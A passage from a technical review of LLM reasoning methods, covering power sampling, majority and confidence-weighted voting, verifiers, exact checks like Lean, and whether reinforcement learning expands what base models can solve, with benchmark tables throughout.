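| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
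| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling, which is 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning gained. Karan and Du reported very different results, but much of the difference comes from their baseline of temperature 1, which does badly on mathematics. Against a baseline of temperature 0.25, their sampler gained 6 and 8 points on the two Qwen models, or 61% and 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained also improved more, so the same gain from sampling would be a smaller share of that improvement.

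On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Each year has only 30 problems and the greedy score comes from one run, so a single problem moves that score by 3.3 points. Power sampling also gave no gain on the larger set of 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 11.1% with greedy decoding. Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the RL-trained model's choices did help, recovering most of the gain from RL training.

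Power sampling's higher average on MATH-500 came mostly from solving the same problems more reliably. In eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two of the 92 problems that ordinary sampling missed. A few more ordinary samples would have added more problems than that, with much less computation. With 16 samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 82.9% at least once, or about 414 problems.

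Karan and Du got a better result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling had higher coverage than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for small numbers of attempts, and about the same coverage for large numbers. In both studies, power sampling solved few problems that the base model could not already solve within a modest number of attempts.

Part of the problem on AIME was that more responses lacked a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) or ended in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). Favouring likely text encourages repetition because a loop can be a very likely path.

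### Do the samplers reach their target?

The weak AIME results could come from the sampler rather than the power distribution, since long answers are harder to sample accurately. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers fail to match the power distribution even on shorter answers. In one Power-SMC run, 64 paths shrank to the equivalent of about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end they shared only 6 different beginnings. Raising the power from 1.5 to 4 should have produced likelier text, but it hardly changed how likely the outputs were. With a power of 4, the original sampler behaved almost like a search that accepts a new ending whenever it is likelier than the old one.

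Talwar and colleagues therefore tried simpler ways to pick likely paths. Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest log-probability under the model, either in total or averaged per token. A version with resampling runs 16 paths in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
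|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-16, total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-16, average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-16 with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Model trained on the power distribution | – | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Best-of-16 with resampling achieved at least 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling on every model. Plain best-of-16 did so only on the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Similarly, Azizi and colleagues found that plain best-of-64 scored 67.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.5% for Power-SMC. Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping unlikely paths early and using the computation for more likely ones, which doesn't require an accurate sample from the power distribution.

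Talwar and colleagues tested the distribution more directly by training each model to imitate its own power distribution (last row of the table). The reward included the original model's log-probability for the path. This training gave the best result on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose GPQA score also rose from 35.1% to 41.0%, but it did worse than Power-SMC on Phi-3.5-mini.

On the base model, the training failed because the outputs became far too short. Short paths tend to be likelier, and raising probabilities to a power magnifies this advantage. With a power of 4, a short answer that is 10 times as likely as a particular worked solution becomes 10,000 times as likely. The original sampler's answers did not become too short, averaging 679 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the practical samplers avoid the problem because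 they do not reach their target distribution.

### Why sharpening can weaken a majority vote

Power sampling returns one answer, but it can be run several times and the answers put to a vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that voting this way can do worse than voting over ordinary samples, even when a single draw from the sharpened distribution is right more often than a single ordinary sample.

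Suppose three paths to the right answer have a probability of 0.12 each, and one path to a wrong answer has 0.22. The remaining 0.42 is spread over many other wrong answers. The right answer has the largest total, 36%, and wins a vote over enough samples. Squaring each path's probability and rescaling so they sum to 1 almost eliminates the scattered wrong answers. The right answer's share rises to about 47%, but the main wrong answer's share rises from 22% to about 53%, so it wins the vote. With a power of 4 instead of 2, the right answer's share falls to about 21%, so even a single sample is less likely to be right than under the original probabilities.

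Yang and colleagues drew eight ordinary samples per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared an equal vote with a vote that weighted each path by the cube of its probability. This weighting corrects ordinary samples so that they estimate the power distribution with a power of 4. The results on LiveAoPSBench (olympiad mathematics problems) and PHYSICS (university physics problems) were as follows.

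| Test and model | One sample | Equal vote | Power-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% |

The weighted vote was less accurate than the equal vote in all six cases. On a third test, in programming, it helped two models and hurt one. For Nemotron-4B on mathematics and physics, it was even less accurate than a single sample. The probabilities of long paths differ so widely that the most likely of the eight paths probably held nearly all the weight and decided the vote. This suggests that the most likely path was often a bad choice for this model.

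Eight ordinary samples give only a rough estimate of the power distribution, so these results do not show exactly how eight fresh draws from it would perform. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with repeated runs of Power-SMC on a set of factual questions, and the two agreed 99.6% of the time. But that check used paths from Power-SMC rather than ordinary sampling, and the questions were fairly easy, with accuracy of about 91%.

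The proposed fix ranks the eight paths by likelihood and caps the extra weight given to the top-ranked ones. This removed the large losses. It beat the equal vote in five of the nine cases, by at most 1.5 points, so likelihood added little information to the vote even with its influence limited in this way.

### When likely paths are correct

Whether a slightly higher power helps on a given problem depends on how likely its correct paths are compared with its wrong ones. If C is the total probability of correct paths under the power distribution, then differentiating with respect to the power gives

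dC/dα = C · (1 − C) · (L₁ − L₀),

where L₁ and L₀ are the average log-probabilities of the correct and wrong paths, with each path weighted by its current probability. Raising the power helps as long as L₁ is larger than L₀. In the voting example, the many unlikely mistakes keep L₀ low at first. Once the power has removed them, the likeliest wrong path dominates L₀, and raising the power further does harm. This is one reason why a moderate power can work better than searching for the single likeliest path.

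Likelier paths should be correct more often when most errors are random slips. A low temperature also removes many of these slips, which may be why it accounts for so much of the gain on MATH-500. Likelihood is a poor guide to correctness when the model makes the same mistake consistently, or when wrong paths are shorter or more repetitive than correct ones. In Wang and Zhou's test without a reasoning prompt, for example, choosing the most probable of ten paths did worse than greedy decoding.

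Some of the evidence linking likelihood to correctness compares solutions to different problems. This can exaggerate the link, because models tend to give both predictable solutions and right answers to easy problems. Karan and Du show that power sampling and reinforcement learning both produce text that is likely under the base model, and that both are more accurate than ordinary sampling. Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher total entropy than right ones across three tests. But a sampler has to choose between paths for the same problem, where the link may be much weaker.

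Raising path probabilities to a power above 1 never changes which of two paths is likelier. If a correct path is half as likely as a wrong one, a power of 4 makes it one sixteenth as likely. Power sampling can still find a correct path that greedy decoding misses, as with "ab", but only because that path was already likelier than each of its competitors. Choosing a correct path over a likelier wrong one requires another signal, such as a unit test that only the correct path passes.

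## Can a correct path be recognised once it is found?

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled path is correct, but someone who asks a question usually wants one answer. A program therefore needs a selector, a rule that picks the answer to return. The accuracy of that answer is

returned accuracy = coverage × share of covered problems where the selector picks a correct answer.

Drawing more samples raises coverage. It often lowers the other factor, because the newly covered problems are those where correct paths are rarest.

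### The gap between coverage and returned accuracy

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. They tried three selection methods, which were a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy, which left it 57 points below coverage at 10,000 samples.

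In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) reanalysed the released samples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, coverage on MATH rose from 80.0% with 16 samples to 95.2% with 1,024, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%. The vote's success rate on covered problems therefore fell from about 75% to 63%. For the smaller model, the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from 27.6 to 48.4 points.

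The gap between voting and coverage is smaller on easier problems. On GSM8K, the larger model's vote was 2.4 points below its coverage with 16 samples. The smaller model covered every GSM8K problem within 10,000 samples, but Bay and Yearick found that the accuracy of its vote levelled off at 87%.

Stronger models also have less to gain from better selection. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) tested six models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that coverage with 32 samples was on average 14.4 points higher than single-sample accuracy. The difference was smallest for strong models that already solved nearly every problem. Voting over the samples recovers part of this difference, so the loss from poor selection is smaller than 14.4 points.

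A right answer can also appear too late to win a vote. If it gets its first vote when a wrong answer has five and only three samples remain, it can no longer win. Li and Li found that this is uncommon. In one test with 16 samples per question, small models sampled the right answer but returned a wrong one in 553 runs. The right answer appeared too late in only 74 of them. In most of the others, it could still have won when it first appeared, but the wrong answers kept getting votes.

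### Majority vote fails when wrong paths agree

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which is majority voting over chains of thought. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method needs no training or access to the model's probabilities, but its success depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

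Suppose a model produces ten paths, two of them correct. Every row of this table has the same coverage and the same share of correct paths.

| Answers of the eight wrong paths | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the leading wrong answer | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2 | 8 | Wrong |
| Three the same, five different | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| All different | 2 | 1 | Right |

Li and Li calculated how large this effect can be with 16 samples. In their example, each sample has a 30% chance of being right, a 10% chance of giving no answer and a 60% chance of being wrong. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, the vote is right 7.4% of the time. If the wrong samples are spread evenly over 32 answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time.

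Making a model's mistakes more varied can therefore help, even if the model makes just as many. Li and Li gave Qwen3.5-4B a word-sorting task and shuffled the input words differently for each sample. The share of correct samples hardly changed, but the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 points.

On harder questions, a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of GPT-4.1's results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those.

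These prompts did not ask for reasoning. In a separate comparison, asking for it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Part of the agreement also came from a preference for certain option positions, regardless of the question.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models get far more of these questions right. But Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than would happen by chance, so pooling votes from different companies' models does not fully solve the problem.

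Li and Li choose an answer by a vote among samples, and they stop sampling as soon as the remaining votes could not change the winner. With a limit of 16 samples, this saved 28% to 30% of the samples and never changed the answer returned.

### The likeliest path is a poor choice

A selector can instead return the path that the model gives the highest probability. Wang and Zhou compared this method with other ways of choosing among the ten paths from CoT-decoding, using PaLM-2 Large without a reasoning prompt.

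| Selector | First 100 GSM8K questions | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy path, no selection | 44% | 57% |
| Highest total log-probability | 37% | 55% |
| Highest average log-probability per token | 51% | 57% |
| Highest answer confidence | 72% | 95% |

Total probability favours short paths, so a bare "60" has an advantage over a worked solution that reaches 64. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage. It helped by 7 points on GSM8K, but with 100 questions that difference could be due to chance. It didn't help on year parity, where the useful paths are not reliably longer than the direct guesses.

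Averaging log-probabilities can introduce a different error. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harder MATH problems. The average log-probability did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for responses that gave no answer.

### What answer confidence detects

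Answer confidence did much better in Wang and Zhou's test, but perhaps mostly because it detects whether the model wrote out its working. Of the 100 most confident paths, 88 contained reasoning steps and 72 were right, so at least 16 paths with reasoning steps ended in a wrong answer.

In another example from the paper, the model's confidence varies with how much working it shows. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars a day. PaLM-2 Large gave these answers on its ten paths.

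| Answer | Kind of path | Confidence of each path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (right) | Four worked solutions | 0.994, 0.911, 0.584, 0.999 | 3.488 |
| 14 | Three direct answers | 0.095, 0.064, 0.083 | 0.242 |
| 16 | One direct answer | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 20 | One wrong calculation | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 10 | One wrong calculation | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The direct answers have very low confidence. The two wrong calculations score much higher, and one scores almost as high as the lowest-scoring correct path. Confidence here separates worked solutions from direct answers more clearly than it separates correct working from incorrect working.

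The earlier results with a reasoning prompt also suggest that confidence is not mainly a measure of correctness. If it were, picking the most confident path should still have clearly beaten a majority vote once written steps were common, but it did not.

Confidence also depends on which tokens the program treats as the answer. As described earlier, measuring it on a restated answer instead of the last number removed much of the gain on arithmetic. Luo and colleagues found that the same change lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points on a task that involves judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. Wang and Zhou had a related problem on yes-or-no tasks, where a model could write "We don't know" with high confidence. They solved it by comparing the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false".

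### Grouping answers that mean the same

Choosing an answer by confidence or by vote requires a way to recognise equivalent answers when their wording can vary. GCoT-decoding turns each answer into a numerical vector that represents its meaning. It adds the answer to the first existing group that is similar enough, or starts a new group if none is. It then adds up the confidence in each group and returns the first answer from the group with the highest total.

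Luo and colleagues' confidence score also favours longer reasoning, because it multiplies answer confidence by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the reasoning's length. This assumes that longer reasoning is more likely to be correct.

They compared three ways to choose from the same kind of paths with Gemma-7B.

| Selector | GSM8K | SQuAD responses with the reference answer | Extra time per question |
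|---|---|---|---|
| Single most confident path | 15.3% | 41.9% | 0 s |
| Groups of similar answers | 21.8% | 54.6% | 0.2 s |
| A language model combines the answers | 22.1% | 55.8% | 8.3 s |

Grouping gave most of the benefit of the language model in a small fraction of the time. It makes the result depend less on one path that happens to score highly.

Similar texts can have different meanings. "She earns 14 dollars" and "She earns 18 dollars" differ by one number, and the vectors representing their meanings may be almost the same. This may be one reason GCoT-decoding did worse than plain CoT-decoding on arithmetic with Gemma-7B. Li and Li prove that merging different wrong answers can never improve a majority vote, since it only combines their votes against the right answer.

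There is some evidence that the groups included answers that were not equivalent. On SQuAD, returning the most confident answer in the winning group instead of the first one lowered Gemma-7B's score from 54.6% to 48.2%. If all the answers in a group had been equivalent, the choice should have mattered less, though the scoring also depends on exact wording.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote uses both the number of paths that reach an answer and the model's confidence in each path. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models on four reasoning benchmarks in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Their best confidence score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to the token "1" when asked to rate its own finished answer as 0 or 1. Each rating adds about 20 tokens of prompt and one generated token to a path of several hundred tokens.

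The program then converts the scores for a question into weights with a softmax, whose temperature sets how much they matter.

Weighting votes by P(True) made a vote over 10 samples as accurate as an equal vote over 18.6 samples on average, which is 46% fewer samples. With the same number of samples, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms.

The researchers also paired correct paths with incorrect ones for the same question and checked how often the correct path had the higher score. Guessing would pick the correct path 50% of the time.

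| Score | Right path scored higher | Calibration error | Samples saved by a weighted vote over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 10% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 30% |
| Average probability of the path's tokens | 59.0% | 0.090 | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 46% |

The score with the lowest calibration error was the least useful for voting. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 95% and every answer to a hard one 5% would be perfectly calibrated, but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

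Kang and colleagues need no extra prompt. They compute a path's self-certainty from the probabilities that the model has already produced:

−(1/(nV)) Σ log(V · p),

where the sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary at each of the path's n positions, and p is the probability of each token. The result is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and rises as the probability becomes more concentrated.

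Returning the path with the highest self-certainty did worse than a majority vote on mathematics. Kang and colleagues therefore rank the N paths by self-certainty and give the vote of the path at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p, where rank 1 is the highest and p is adjustable. If p is 0, every path's vote counts equally, and if p is very large, the answer comes from the top-ranked path.

This weighting can let the right answer win in the example with two right paths and eight wrong ones that agree. If the right paths rank first and second, they lose by 36 to 19 with a power of 1 but win by 1,729 to 1,296 with a power of 3. If one wrong path ranks above them, the right paths lose by 1,784 to 1,241 even with a power of 3. The weighting works only if the ranking is very good. P(True), the best score in the comparison above, still ranked the right path below the wrong one in more than a third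 of the pairs.

### Filtering long reasoning paths

Averaging confidence over a long chain of thought can hide a short passage where the reasoning breaks down. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure confidence over shorter stretches instead. At each position, they take the average negative log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This number is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. They average it over windows of up to 2,048 tokens, or over the last 2,048 tokens of a path, which they call tail confidence.

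The table compares an equal vote over 512 paths with a weighted vote that keeps only the 10% with the highest tail confidence.

| Test and model | One path | Equal vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-8B | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-8B | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
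| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-32B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The filter raised one model's score on HMMT by 14 points and lowered another's by 4. Each test has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to about four problems and one problem respectively. Keeping the top 90% of paths was safer but seldom changed the score much. Fu and colleagues warn that a vote over very few paths can give the wrong answer if the model is confidently biased towards it.

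The method can also save computation by abandoning low-confidence paths early. For each question, the program first generates 16 complete paths and sets a threshold from their lowest window scores. It then stops any later path whose confidence drops below the threshold, and stops sampling new paths once the answers agree strongly enough. This cut generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with a full vote.

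Such savings matter because majority votes over many paths take a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% by majority vote takes 511 extra paths per question and 100 million extra tokens in total.

### Trained verifiers

A separate verifier can use information that the model's own confidence lacks. Brown and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored well on a standard reasoning benchmark for reward models. But when they used it to pick the highest-scoring answer, accuracy stopped improving at around 100 samples, as it did with majority voting. The reasoning behind right answers on GSM8K was mostly valid, which they take as a sign that a better verifier could improve on this result.

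Reward models also take more compute than confidence scores. Kang and colleagues note that they often need as many parameters as the model they judge and become unreliable on material unlike their training data. Sampling many paths also makes it more likely that a wrong answer will score well because of a weakness in the scoring.

Rare correct paths demand an extremely accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct path and a share f of the wrong ones. If a share s of all paths is correct, the correct share of the accepted paths is

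s / (s + (1 − s) · f).

When half of the paths are correct and a verifier accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, 99% of the paths it accepts are correct. When only one path in 1,000 is correct, that falls to 9% with the same verifier. To reach 99%, the verifier could accept only about one in 100,000 incorrect paths.

### Tasks with exact checks

For some tasks, a program can reliably check whether an answer is correct. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so a wrong proof of the stated theorem cannot pass. If only one of 1,000 samples is a correct proof, it would get a single vote under majority voting, but a program that runs the checker on every sample can find it and return it. On such tasks, increasing coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, also increases the share of problems for which the system returns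 a correct answer.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a model that also translates the problem into Lean may prove a different theorem from the one intended.

Tests for computer programs are less strict, because they cover a limited set of inputs and a faulty program may handle all of them. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found programming contest problems that allow several correct outputs but have tests that accept only one. In two SWE-bench Lite problems, some programs passed or failed by luck because they left the order of a set of items unspecified.

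Researchers can check short answers to mathematics problems exactly only in a benchmark, where they have the answer key. A user with a new problem has no key, so they cannot get accuracy as high as the coverage reported for MATH or AIME.

A partial check can still improve a vote. In the word-sorting task, a correct answer must contain exactly the words in the question, which a program can verify without knowing the correct order. Li and Li took the samples with shuffled inputs and removed the answers that failed this check. The vote's accuracy on 384 new questions rose from 74.2% to 92.2%. The filter corrected 69 of the vote's results and made no correct result wrong, because it never removes a correct answer.

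Even an exact check cannot find a correct path if the model has not sampled one. *AutoformBench* (2026) gave nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, 341 tasks of formalising advanced mathematics in Lean. Of these, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none. Adding a weaker model's attempts to a stronger model's would rarely have helped, because in the median pair the stronger model missed only two of the tasks that the weaker one solved.

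## What does reinforcement learning do to paths the base model misses?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes which paths a model samples. RL-trained models solve far more problems on the first attempt than their base models, and researchers disagree about why. Training may only raise the probability of correct paths that the base model occasionally produced, or it may also create paths that the base model could not reach with any practical number of samples.

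### Coverage before and after training

The best-known evidence that RL only surfaces existing paths comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the coverage of Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and questions about images, where RL started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

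The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

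Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but right afterwards. On these problems, single samples from the base model were right 23.5% of the time. Four samples included a right answer 60% of the time, and 64 samples included one for all 29 problems. Greedy decoding had therefore missed paths that were fairly common. However, GSM8K is easy, so this is weak evidence about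 problems at the edge of a model's ability.

Part of the first-attempt gain comes from better formatting, not better reasoning. In another experiment, Du and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote it in the required format. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 5.0% to 17.5%, largely because the share of responses in that format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored formatting. The researchers then strengthened a few patterns in the untrained model's internal activity, mostly those linked to step breaks, arithmetic signs and answer formatting. This alone raised the untrained model's accuracy to 19.2%.

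Coverage falls further as training continues. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B while Yue and colleagues trained it with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
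| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. On the training problems, pass@1 kept climbing, from 26.1% to 42.5%, which means much of the later training improved the model only on problems it had already seen.

Models trained with RL sometimes have higher coverage than the base model even at 256 attempts. Of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, three ended with slightly higher coverage than the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH-500. These differences are at most 1.2 points, so the safer conclusion is that RL left coverage about the same, and that long training on the same problems reduced it.

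### How rewarding one correct path can hide another

The reduction follows from how RL assigns credit. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.1%, a group of eight answers contains a right one less than 1% of the time.

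Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive what happens to the tokens that the model does sample. In a simplified setting with a single choice of token, the score of token v changes on average by

η · p(v) · [A(v) − Σ p(u) · A(u)],

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability of each token, A is its advantage, and the sum runs over all tokens u. Because of the factor p(v), tokens that are already common change fastest.

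Suppose that tokens A and B both always lead to the right answer, with probabilities of 60% and 10%, while token C has a probability of 30% and always leads to a wrong one. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B are each 0.3 above it and C is 0.7 below. With a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, one average update adds 0.18 to A's score and only 0.03 to B's. After the softmax, A's probability rises to 67.5% and B's falls to 9.7%, even though B always leads to the right answer. If training continues in small steps until C is down to 1%, A has about 96% and B about 3%. It then takes 24 samples instead of 7 to have an even chance of seeing B at least once.

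Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A also works. But the same network answers every problem, so training it to choose A here can also make it choose A on a problem that only B solves.

Zhang and colleagues, whose power sampling tests were described earlier, measured this narrowing by drawing 16 responses to each AIME problem and comparing the first 300 characters. Qwen3-4B-Base produced 15.6 different openings per problem on average, and its RL-trained version produced 3.2. The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

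Raising the temperature flattens all of an RL-trained model's probabilities but does not restore the particular alternatives that training made less likely. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until such a model's output entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yao and colleagues argue that much longer training can reverse the loss. Once a common, fairly good token is near its maximum, its score barely moves. If the model then samples a rare token that succeeds more often, the rare token gets a positive advantage and starts to replace the common one. This works only if the rare token is sampled during training, and it does not help an alternative that is merely as good as the favourite, like B.

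### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Judging base models by their final answers alone may give them too much credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with CoT-Pass@K, which requires both valid reasoning and a right answer. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times.

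The base model again caught up when only final answers were graded. But the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires valid reasoning, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

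They also explain why a checker that sees only answers can still improve reasoning. Let valid reasoning lead to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and let c be the share of valid chains of thought. The average advantages are then

valid: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ, flawed: −c(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so training favours valid reasoning on average. A flawed path that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward, however. In the researchers' own training run, the model was answering nearly all the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, yet a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

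The proof is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since both expect valid paths to become more common. The AIME curves do challenge Yue and colleagues' view, but they depend on the judge's verdicts. Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges often accept solutions with altered or missing steps. A judge may also reject a short but sound solution as incomplete, which would lower the score of a base model that writes less. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues also checked solutions by hand and found valid paths for most of the hard problems they examined, but they examined few problems and used a smaller model. Neither set of checks is large enough to settle how many AIME problems a base model can solve with sound reasoning in 1,000 attempts.

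### Longer training and a wider range of tasks

Another reply is that earlier RL runs were too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project started with a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model and trained it for much longer, penalizing drift from a reference copy and periodically resetting that copy. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the trained model on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts depending on the task.

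The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved 2,388. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Some of these changes are luck. If a model has a one in n chance of solving a question on each attempt, there is almost a 50% chance that only one of two runs of n attempts will solve it. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the imbalance.

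Results differ greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. The table gives results for the first version of ProRL, except on hard graph colouring and leg counting, where Wu and colleagues call the model ProRL without giving a version.

| Task | Attempts per question | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
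| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

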